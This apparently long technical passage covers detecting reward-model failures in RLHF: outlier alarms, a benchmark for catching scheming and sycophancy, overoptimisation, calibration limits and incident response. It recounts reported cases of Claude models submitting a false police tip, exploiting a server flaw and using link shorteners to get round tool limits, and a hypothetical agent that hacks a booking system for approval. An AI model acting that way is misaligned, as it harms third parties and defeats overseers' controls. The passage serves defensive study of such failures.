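The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the familiar representations varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An answer that is 5 above average on both has a distance of about 5, almost all of it from the second number.

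Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model, InfoRM, to make this distance informative. Its training maximises

I(S; Y) − c × I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text, S its representation, Y the recorded preference and c a weight. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term favours representations that predict which answer people preferred, and the second penalises any other information about the text.

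Their alarm is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). The developer computes the representations of many answers from the starting policy, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from their mean to each of the trained policy's answers. If the starting policy's representations follow a bell curve in d dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which the developer can use to calculate a p-value for each new answer. MOP is the share of new answers with a p-value below a chosen level, such as 1%. With 128 dimensions, the 1% cut-off is a squared distance of about 168, and an unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%.

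In tests with four language models, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared. Answers that GPT-4 classed as reward hacking lay much further out than the rest. However, GPT-4 checked only for severe repetition, needless refusals and answers that strayed from the question, so a fluent, flattering answer that stayed on topic would have passed. InfoRM also discards information that didn't affect past preferences, so it might not register a new habit such as mentioning goblins.

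Miao and colleagues then used MOP to decide when to stop training a policy based on Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. In GPT-4 evaluations, stopping early gave substantially better answers than training to the end, and better answers than training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This is the most direct evidence that a label-free alarm can prevent harm from a reward model, but it covers one language model and two sets of prompts, both mainly about helpfulness. Miao and colleagues found hacking more common on prompts that test harmlessness.

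Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A developer therefore can't rely on computing the same distance inside an existing reward model, and has to run InfoRM alongside it as a separate monitor.

### MOOD and the cost of novelty

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether measuring novelty helps find failures that nobody anticipated. Commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then tested these classifiers on those seven kinds in a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), setting each alarm threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

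The table shows the share of failures flagged by a classifier alone and by the same classifier combined with two measures of novelty (Mahalanobis distance and perplexity). Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words of a conversation.

| Failure | Classifier alone | With novelty measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
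| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, it rose from about 31% to 39%. A small classifier with a novelty measure did at least as well as a classifier 20 times its size that lacked the measure. An ensemble of five classifiers did slightly worse than a single classifier because the five classifiers' outputs were highly correlated.

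Most of the gains were in detecting failures that change the whole text. Flattery affects many words, so perplexity alone raised detection of sycophancy by about 9 points, while distance raised it by 4. A lie about a failed tool may be only one sentence in an otherwise ordinary conversation, and averaging over all the words hides it.

MOOD also tests the classifier on harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which was absent from the training data. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but combined with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the distance measure's reference data cut this to 7.6% and left the detection of failures unchanged. This repair needs few examples, but someone must first check that they are harmless, so it also depends on human labels. MOOD tests safety classifiers rather than reward models, although both are learned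 stand-ins for human judgement.

### Shifts in the distribution of scores

The reward model's own output is the easiest signal to collect. Before release, the developer records the gap between the two answers' scores for each pair in a held-out set. Each week, the developer computes the same gaps for pairs from deployment and tests whether the two sets of gaps could come from the same distribution. Gaps are better than raw scores because a Bradley–Terry model's scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, so a change in the mix of prompts can move the average raw score.

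Score leads can shift without any fault, for example because users start asking more divisive questions. They can also stay the same when a change in users' tastes has caused a fault. Training is meant to raise scores, so a rise afterward doesn't show whether there is a fault, but an unusually large rise may still be a warning, as it was with Meta's twelfth chat model.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of the three signals on classifiers. In each test, the new data made the classifier worse, and each method had a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The heart disease and tissue data came from different hospitals, and the photographs came from a newly collected version of a standard test set. Each cell gives the detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 unlabelled examples.

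| Method | Signal | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | Disagreement | 38 / 25 / 69% | 40 / 45 / 74% | 89 / 93 / 99% |
| Detectron | Disagreement | 24 / 57 / 82% | 37 / 54 / 83% | 97 / 100 / 96% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance | 11 / 36 / 66% | 5 / 3 / 4% | 16 / 40 / 89% |
| Black Box Shift Detection | Output distribution | 13 / 22 / 46% | 7 / 5 / 12% | 16 / 38 / 87% |

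On the photographs, where the change was subtle, tests based on distance and output distribution did no better than chance, while those based on disagreement usually detected the fault with 50 examples. Detectron often did better than D3M, but it needs the original training data and further training during deployment. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points around its 69% on heart disease.

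### What a label-free alarm can justify

It makes sense to use audit labels on the conversations that a label-free monitor flags. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains an unfamiliar failure, and the monitor performs as well as the best combination did on MOOD, catching 39% of failures and flagging 1% of safe conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 1,040, of which 39 would be real failures. Auditors would find failures in about 3.8% of the flagged conversations, compared with 0.1% of a random sample, or about 38 times as many per label. If 1,000 of the harmless conversations were in a new language like the Swahili ones, the share of flagged conversations with real failures would drop to about 1.9%.

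The alarm would miss the other 61 failures, so the developer still needs human labels for some randomly chosen conversations. Those labels are also the only way to notice that tastes have changed. An alarm can justify steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a training run or delaying a release until the labels arrive. It is weak grounds for retraining a reward model, because more than 96% of the flagged conversations in this example are fine.

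To settle the dispute, a developer could run all three signals on a deployed reward model while collecting random audit labels whether or not an alarm fires. Ten releases in ten languages would give 100 batches. Each batch would need about 200 labels to reveal a gap like the one in the running example. At the prices reported earlier, the labels would cost between $2,000 and $31,000 in total. The developer would fix the alarm thresholds in advance and have new people label any batch that looks faulty, to rule out chance. If alarms preceded most of the confirmed faults and were rare in sound batches, the developer could use labels mainly to confirm alarms. If most faults came from changed tastes or from errors that all the models share, the alarms would miss them, and the developer would have to keep collecting random labels.

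## Which harmful errors can pass every check of fit?

Even if the developer collects those random labels and the reward model passes every check, the system can still do harm. Passing means that when the model forecasts a 65% chance that people will prefer an answer, they choose it 65% of the time, in every language and every week. But the votes may not reflect what people value, training may push the policy towards the few answers that the model scores wrongly, or the labels may reward the wrong thing. Some harms are too rare to appear in the sample. In theory, a forecasting method can also pass a calibration test with no information about the outcomes.

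### Different values can predict the same choices

A developer can see which answer people chose but not why. After recalibration, the model in the running example scores one answer 0.62 points above the other, which correctly predicts that people choose it 65% of the time. The higher-scoring answer might be better by the full 0.62 points. The two answers might also be equally good, with the higher-scoring one gaining 0.62 points from its confident tone. Or it could be 0.38 points worse and gain a full point from its tone. All three explanations predict 65%, so collecting more ordinary votes can't show which is right. If the third is true, training on these scores will teach a policy to give worse answers in a more confident tone.

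A latent variable is a quantity that never appears in the data, such as how much a person values an answer. Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a misspecified model can predict choices well and still get the latent variable wrong. Suppose a model infers which drinks people like from their purchases but has no information about the weather. If people buy cold drinks on warm days, the model may attribute this to something else that happens to vary with temperature, or treat people's choices as more random than they are. Its predictions can then fail when conditions change.

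Steinhardt proposes requiring good predictions in many situations, including ones unlike the training data. In the voting example, the developer could rewrite both answers in the same flat tone and ask new people to choose between them. If the favourite is 0.38 points worse, it should win only about 41% of the new votes. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 43 votes are enough to distinguish 41% from 65%, and about 320 are enough to distinguish 41% from 50%.

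This takes little effort, but somebody has to suspect that tone matters. Steinhardt also says it is unclear how to train a model for situations that nobody has observed. Some values may not show up in any choice a person makes. For example, a person who opens a gambling app in every experiment a researcher can devise may still wish to stop.

### How much an error about people distorts the inferred reward

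Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a wrong assumption about human behaviour can distort the inferred reward. They measured the error in the assumption by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between people's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

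Hong and colleagues' first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, a person's behaviour could be as close as you like to the assumed model while the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible value. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record. For example, a driver might be very likely to turn the wheel by 12.31 degrees and very unlikely to turn it by 12.32. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

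Their second theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed behaviour. With c = 0.1 and D = 0.002, the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving that limit requires cutting D to a quarter.

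Experiments supported the second theorem. Some used simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance. Another used recordings of 10 people landing a simulated spacecraft. They often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the assumed model matched these habits, the more accurately researchers could use it to infer where people were trying to land.

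However, a check of fit cannot measure D, because D compares real behaviour with what the model would predict from the true reward, which nobody knows. A check of fit uses the inferred reward instead. In the tone example, the recalibrated model matches the votes exactly, even though the inferred lead is wrong by a full point. With the true lead of −0.38 points, the model would predict 41%, so D is about 0.12. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data once the model of behaviour is right, which excludes cases where several rewards fit equally well.

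*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly treating people as noisy but unbiased harmed reward inference far more than changing which bias they had, as long as the model accounted for that bias. Research on human biases therefore seems worth the effort.

### Training seeks out the model's mistakes

A reward model can be right about nearly all ordinary answers and wrong about the few that training will favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against those, and tracked the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score R followed two curves:

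R(d) = d(α − βd) when the system picks the best of n candidate answers,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the penalty weight. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of n works best at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and the gain is gone by d = 5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

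The fall in the gold score implies some error other than random noise. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal variance, half of any rise in the smaller model's score would be a rise in the gold score, and more optimisation would always help.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. In their theory, the gain in quality is at most

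σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the data's limit on the gain by only 37%. They recommend that K grow in line with ln(pM). For 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that gives about 7 nats. Their experiments fitted the predicted dependence on M well, but the final judge was again a reward model, so any bias it had counted as quality.

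Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses how training amplifies a misspecified reward. He writes the reward as

r = w × q + (1 − w) × s,

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward, and w is the weight on acceptability. By the earlier formula, training weights each answer by e^(r/λ), so a smaller penalty weight λ means stronger optimisation.

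Suppose w = 0.4 and the starting policy gives three kinds of answers. Sound but plain answers make up 70% and earn a reward of 0.4. Poor, plain answers make up 28% and earn 0. Poor but impressive answers make up 2% and earn 0.6. If you draw two answers of different quality, the reward model scores the better one higher 93% of the time.

| Training | Average reward | Sound answers | Poor but impressive answers |
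|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 70% | 2% |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.39 | 88% | 7% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.43 | 82% | 17% |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.52 | 39% | 61% |

The reward rises throughout, but quality rises and then collapses. A sample of 400 answers from the starting policy would contain only about eight of the impressive ones. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests visual reward models for robots, uses the same exponential formula to predict which outcomes training will amplify. It found a failure masked on exactly those outcomes.

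The best solution to this problem is to audit the policy after training. With λ = 0.05, most answers in the audit would be impressive but poor, and careful auditors would see that the reward model gives the wrong ones higher scores. The main danger is relying on older data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise concludes that a reward model has to be reliable on the answers that optimisation leads to, as well as accurate on held-out comparisons.

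Developers can also optimise less. Gans recommends a larger λ when the system can't generate several answers and then choose among them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. But finding the right limit requires a measure of quality other than the reward. The reward column of the table doesn't show that λ = 0.2 is better than λ = 0.05.

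### Stopping when an outside score falls

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose using an outside test to decide when to stop training. Their system tests each run at regular intervals, ends it after two consecutive falls in the score, and keeps the best version. They simulated all of the runs. In the main experiment, 60% of the reinforcement learning runs eventually overoptimised and the other 40% stayed healthy.

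| Rule for stopping | Overoptimised runs caught | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the outside score (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |

98.3% of the runs that EvalStop ended were overoptimised. When the researchers made the outside scores much noisier, it caught 69.6% of the overoptimised runs and stopped 14% of the healthy ones. Testing less often reduced the computation EvalStop saved, from 24% of the planned total with a test after every 5% of training to less than 1% with a test after every 30%.

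These results support watching an outside score instead of the training loss. They don't show how often a real outside score would reveal a fault, because in the simulation the score always fell when a run overoptimised. A real score may keep rising if flattery also impresses whoever grades the outside test. The researchers say the main validation still missing is on real training records.

### When the labels reward the wrong thing

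In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind describes an imaginary agent that must book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up. A reward model that predicted this thumbs-up would have been correct, and an auditor who sees only the confirmation will agree with the user. In a real case, the GPT-4o update, users approved of a faulty model. Dragan also mentions an experiment with a known true reward, in which training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval while actual performance got worse.

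*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that such failures rarely look like a collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in annotators' state can bias the reward model, and how that bias can then grow during training. Suppose tired annotators give short answers an extra 0.2 points. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Checking the reward model against fresh labels from equally tired annotators would not reveal the bias.

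An independent measure of the outcome can help here, but more labels of the same kind won't. An auditor with access to the restaurant's records would notice the missing customer. If 5% of the agent's bookings displaced someone, auditing 60 bookings would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For code, the developer can run tests that the policy has never seen. For advice about a family quarrel, people may not agree on which outcome to measure.

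The measure also has to be independent. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system. Auditors treated its output as the truth, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran local branches. Bajaj distinguishes incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, from structural blindness, where no available signal could reveal the fault. If the restaurant keeps a log of changed bookings, its blindness is incidental.

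A system can also change what people want. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users until they expect praise. If the developer retrains the reward model on recent votes, its forecasts fit again because it has learned the users' new tastes. To detect this change, the developer could keep a random group of users on the old version for several months, then ask both groups to judge the same answers. If 50% of that group and 60% of the other users prefer the flattering answer, testing about 520 people per group gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The result would show that the product changed people's tastes, but the developer would still have to decide whose tastes the reward model should follow.

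### Harms too rare for the sample

A developer needs about 3,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of including a harm that occurs once in 1,000. If the developer finds none in 3,000, the harm could still occur at that rate, which would mean 1,000 harms a day in a product with a million daily conversations. In general, after n conversations with no harm found, the rate could still be about 3/n, because the chance of missing a harm with rate q is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q is 3/n.

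| Random labels, none showing harm | Rate still possible | Cost at $0.10 to $1.55 per label |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $30 to $465 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $300 to $4,650 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $3,000 to $46,500 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $300,000 to $4.65 million |

The table assumes that auditors recognise every harm they see. If they miss half, the possible rates double. Calibration checks are even less sensitive, because a fault that affects one comparison in 1,000 can change the overall win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 3-point tolerance discussed earlier.

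Deliberate probing can reduce the number of labels needed to find a rare harm. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and half of the cases involve questions about medication, which make up 1% of traffic. The harm then occurs in 0.5% of medication questions, so a 95% chance of finding a case takes 600 labels from those questions, compared with 30,000 from all traffic. Testers can also write difficult prompts, which can reveal a harm before any user encounters it.

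However, testers probe only where they think to look, and their prompts don't show how often a harm occurs in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour during probing may therefore not carry over to real conversations. Developers need random samples to estimate common harms and probing to search for severe ones. If a harm would be unacceptable even once in a million conversations, finding no cases in a random sample of practical size is only weak evidence that the harm is rare enough.

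### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

In 1982 Dawid showed that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated too. Their theorem, as stated in *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), is that anyone can use a random device to produce forecasts that will eventually be calibrated, with probability one, for every infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes.

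One way to do this is to record how often "yes" has occurred after each possible forecast, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. "Yes" can't have occurred too rarely after a forecast of 0%, or too often after 100%. So either some forecast has been exactly right so far, or "yes" has occurred too often after one forecast and too rarely after the next higher one. Choosing randomly between those two forecasts, with suitable odds, keeps the errors from building up whatever happens next.

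Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes that followed. If a forecaster who announces the true probabilities is very likely to pass such a test, whatever those probabilities are, then someone with no knowledge can also forecast in a way that is very likely to pass, whatever sequence of outcomes follows. His extension covers the e-processes described earlier, provided the forecaster knows how the gambler will bet.

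The trick above doesn't work for a reward model with frozen weights, because the model doesn't adjust its forecasts to earlier votes. But frequent recalibration can have a similar effect. If a developer resets every bin to last week's win rate, the model will often pass this week's calibration test, even if its scores contain almost no information about which answer is better. For most reward models this is probably a smaller danger than corrupt labels, but it is a reason not to accept calibration alone as proof of quality.

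Olszewski and Sandroni built a test that an ignorant forecaster can't always pass. The test also depends on what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently, which breaks Dawid's rule that only the issued forecasts should count. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) instead studies whether forecasters will accept a contract whose payment depends on the outcomes.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes two earlier tests of this kind. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein compared the probabilities that two forecasters had assigned to the observed outcomes. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts are close to the true probabilities. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart instead checked each forecaster's calibration separately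 for each combination of forecasts that the forecasters give.

Suppose model X gives the favourite a 65% chance of winning in every comparison. Model Y gives it 80% in half of the comparisons and 50% in the other half, and both of Y's figures are right. X is calibrated overall, since its favourites win 65% of the time, but its prediction is too low where Y predicts 80% and too high where Y predicts 50%. A set of about 59 labels will typically be 20 times as probable under Y as under X.

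Comparing two models can't always show which is right. Kavaler and Smorodinsky proved that if a test never ranks the wrong forecaster above one who knows the true probabilities, it must sometimes be inconclusive. Their own test is sure to pick the right forecaster only when the two sets of forecasts differ so much that, in the long run, no sequence of outcomes is plausible under both. A comparison also doesn't help if both models have the same fault, as reward models from the same pretraining run often do.

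### Measuring what the checks miss

Bajaj collected 36 real incidents from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and public postmortems, and classed 53% of them as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual reviews, weeks or months later. Silent failures do happen, but we can't tell from this figure how much harm the checks of fit miss, because the sample is small, it leaves out incidents that nobody ever discovered, and most of the systems in it probably never had such checks.

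Estimating directly how often harmful errors pass every check would need a trial like the one proposed for label-free alarms, but with in-depth audits instead of votes. Ten developers could agree on what counts as harm, then each draw 3,000 random conversations over a year. Auditors who had not seen the reward model's scores would check the facts, read the system's logs and, where users agreed, ask them weeks later what had happened. For each harmful conversation, the developers would then look up whether any check had already flagged the same kind of conversation. They would need to do the same for harmless conversations, since a check that flags everything would catch every harm.

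The developers could also plant faults in test versions of their systems, including a bias shared by the annotators and a harm that appears only on one rare topic. This would show which faults each check can detect, while the audits would show how common those faults are in practice.

At $20 per conversation, the audits would cost $600,000. If one conversation in 500 were harmful, they would find about 60 cases. From these, the developers could estimate, to within about 13 percentage points, the share of harmful conversations that the checks missed, which is enough to tell whether it was closer to a tenth or a half. The sample would almost certainly not include harms that occur once in a million conversations.

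## What to do after an alarm: confirm, contain, diagnose, repair

An alarm signals that a model's predictions or a system's behaviour may no longer match what the developer expected. It doesn't show why, and it may be false. Someone has to decide whether to pause anything, what to investigate and when to trust the system again, often before all the evidence is available. These decisions go faster if the developer has assigned them beforehand. The table shows one way to do this for a company that runs a chatbot. The people and times are suggestions, not an established standard. For a robot, the first two steps would have to happen within a fraction of a second.

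| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a data fault | Engineer on duty | Test pairs with known answers, recomputed scores | Within an hour |
| Contain | Engineer on duty, or software within agreed limits | The alarm, and the harm a real fault could do | Minutes to an hour |
| Confirm | Head of the audit team | About 200 fresh labels | One working day |
| Diagnose | Reward-model team | Which checks fail and which pass | Days |
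| Repair | Reward-model team | The diagnosis | Days to weeks |
| Revalidate | People who did not make the repair | Checks that played no part in it | Days |
| Return to service | A named senior manager | Criteria written before the repair | In stages, over a week or two |
| Record | Incident lead | Logs, versions, times and reasons | From the first minute |

Recording starts with the alarm, though the table lists it last because the incident lead writes the final account at the end. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early proposal for incident response, recommends spending the first six hours preserving evidence before interpreting it. The team secures the logs and notes which versions of the models and tests were in use. Restarting or replacing the system first may destroy the only data that could explain the fault.

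### Ruling out a data fault

Engineers can test for logging bugs like the earlier one, which swapped the two answers in a quarter of the records, by keeping a set of test pairs in which one answer is plainly useless. They vote for the good answer in each pair and send the votes through the same system as real ones. With this bug, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of 20 test pairs comes back reversed.

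Engineers should also run the archived reward model on a hundred logged pairs and compare its probabilities with the logged ones. A mismatch suggests that the product is running the wrong version or formatting its prompts differently. Engineers can then repeat the failed check, leaving out one source of labels at a time. If the check passes without the labels from a new team of annotators, that team's instructions are a more likely cause than the reward model.

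These tests take minutes, so they come before containment. If the possible harm is severe, one person can contain the system while another runs the tests. Finding a bug doesn't prove that the model is sound, so the engineers still have to repeat the original check on corrected data.

### Why containment often comes before confirmation

Suppose a fault starts in 2% of weeks, and a weekly check catches 90% of faults but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the weeks without one. Over 1,000 weeks, the check would catch 18 of the 20 faults and raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 weeks. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, would be real.

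It may seem sensible to wait for fresh labels before acting on an alarm that is probably false. But the fault, if real, does harm in the meantime. Write p for the probability that the alarm is real, C for the cost of containment, and H for the harm that containment prevents if the alarm is real. The developer pays C either way, so containment is worthwhile on average if

p × H > C, or H / C > 1 / p = 67/18 ≈ 3.7.

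Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and rolling back to the previous version makes its answers slightly worse, at a cost of one cent per conversation. A one-day rollback then costs $10,000. If the suspected fault is real and would harm the user in one of every 1,000 conversations, the rollback prevents 1,000 harms, so it is worthwhile if each harm is at least as bad as losing $10.

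The same calculation can show that containment is not worth the cost. If a training run uses $20,000 of computing a day, pausing it for a day wastes $20,000. Continuing on a faulty reward also wastes about $20,000, because the developer has to discard the day's work. That is well short of 3.7 times the cost of pausing. It is cheaper to save a checkpoint, let the run continue, and block the release of anything trained after the alarm until the labels arrive. Pausing makes more sense if the policy can do damage during training, for example because it can reach the internet. Axios reported that Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after Claude took unauthorised actions (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

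The threshold of 3.7 depends heavily on the assumed rates. If false alarms occurred in only 1% of weeks without a fault, 65% of alarms would be real and the threshold would fall to about 1.5. If faults started in only 0.5% of weeks, 8% of alarms would be real and the threshold would rise to about 12. The length of the wait matters less, because both the harm and the cost usually grow each day.

This assumes the developer can undo the containment. Deleting a model or retraining it on the suspicious votes can cause a permanent loss, so those steps should wait until the developer confirms the alarm.

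### Five ways to contain a fault

| Measure | Typical speed | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training on the suspect reward | Minutes | Further damage to the policy in training | The released policy |
| Narrow the system's permissions | Minutes | Whole classes of action, whatever their cause | Bad answers |
| Change its instructions | Hours | Behaviour that someone has identified | The cause, and anything the instructions omit |
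| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Faults that began after that version | Faults that both versions share |
| Switch to a fallback | Seconds, if prepared | Reliance on the suspect model | Lower quality or capacity |

When a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI first gave it new instructions and then rolled back the update. Instructions are quick to write, but they cover only the cases the writer thinks of.

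An incident at Anthropic shows how they can fall short. In July 2026 the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a made-up account of seeing someone nearby. The cause may have had nothing to do with a reward model, but the response to the incident shows how these measures compare.

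Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and similar cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. A new instruction against submitting forms would have addressed only one of the four. Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This blocks all four kinds in those evaluations, even if nobody knows why they happened, but Anthropic can't test how its models behave on real websites until it restores access.

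Rolling back requires a version from before the fault began. The earlier audits of training runs showed that the checkpoint just before the alarm may already contain the fault, so the developer should run the failed check on the older version before restoring it.

The right fallback depends on how the product uses the model. A product that generates sixteen answers and returns the one with the highest score can return the first answer instead. People can take over only a small part of the traffic. At ten minutes per conversation, one person handles about 48 in an eight-hour day, so a million conversations a day would require more than 20,000 people. If people handled only questions about medication, and these made up 1% of traffic, about 200 would be enough.

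### Fallbacks that don't depend on the failed model

For agents that plan with a world model, the fallback needs its own safety case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems combine a world model, a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The proof depends on the world model, so if an alarm shows that the world no longer behaves as the model predicts, the proof may no longer apply to the agent's situation.

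A failure rate estimated from testing, without a proof, may no longer hold when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing its test driver, after which other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. An alarm on the car's model of other drivers should therefore trigger a fallback that doesn't rely on that model, such as slowing down, leaving more distance and pulling over. Engineers can check such a simple controller under much more pessimistic assumptions about other traffic.

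Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the failure rates of two redundant components multiply if the components fail independently. If the main system and the fallback each fail in one hour out of 1,000, independent failures would coincide in about one hour in a million. If the fallback uses the same world model, the two could easily fail together, in as many as one hour out of 1,000. An older reward model from the same pretraining run is a poor fallback for the same reason.

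Developers also have to test the fallback regularly. A controller that last ran a year ago may not work with the current sensors, and a human team that never practises may be slow to take over.

### Automatic shutoff and human judgement

Software should contain a fault without waiting for human approval when a person would be too slow and the measure is easy to undo. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so Anthropic loses only one test run if the alarm is false.

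OpenAI offers companies that build agents on its models a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions separately from the agent's work. The monitor can stop the conversation, though for some types of connection it can only send alerts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may already be complete before the monitor steps in, and that stopping the conversation does not undo it. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders therefore need a check or human approval before the agent acts.

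OpenAI treats a flag as a reason to review the agent's actions, not as proof of wrongdoing. Once the monitor stops a conversation, the company running the agent should block further actions and not retry the task automatically. It should keep the records and have a person compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. A notice that the conversation has paused confirms only that the monitor registered a block, so the person also has to check that the agent has stopped.

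Larger measures require judgement because people may depend on the system. Microsoft could take its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 because hardly anyone relied on it. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, a sudden shutdown could do more harm than the fault. The developer and the hospital need to agree on a fallback before release, and the developer may have to keep the service running for such customers while restricting it for everyone else.

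Stronger measures should require stronger evidence. A developer that runs 50 weekly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, can expect two or three false alarms a week. If each one shut the product down, staff would soon disable the checks. With the e-process described earlier, software could block new releases when the fortune reaches £20 and roll back when it reaches £1,000. A sound model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the second threshold. In the running example, reaching it takes about 64 more labels.

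Containing a model should require less authority than resuming its normal use. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Similarly, the engineer on duty should be able to restrict a model at any hour without an executive's approval. Resuming should require approval from someone more senior, because the people who want the product back online are often under commercial pressure.

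### Confirming the fault on fresh labels

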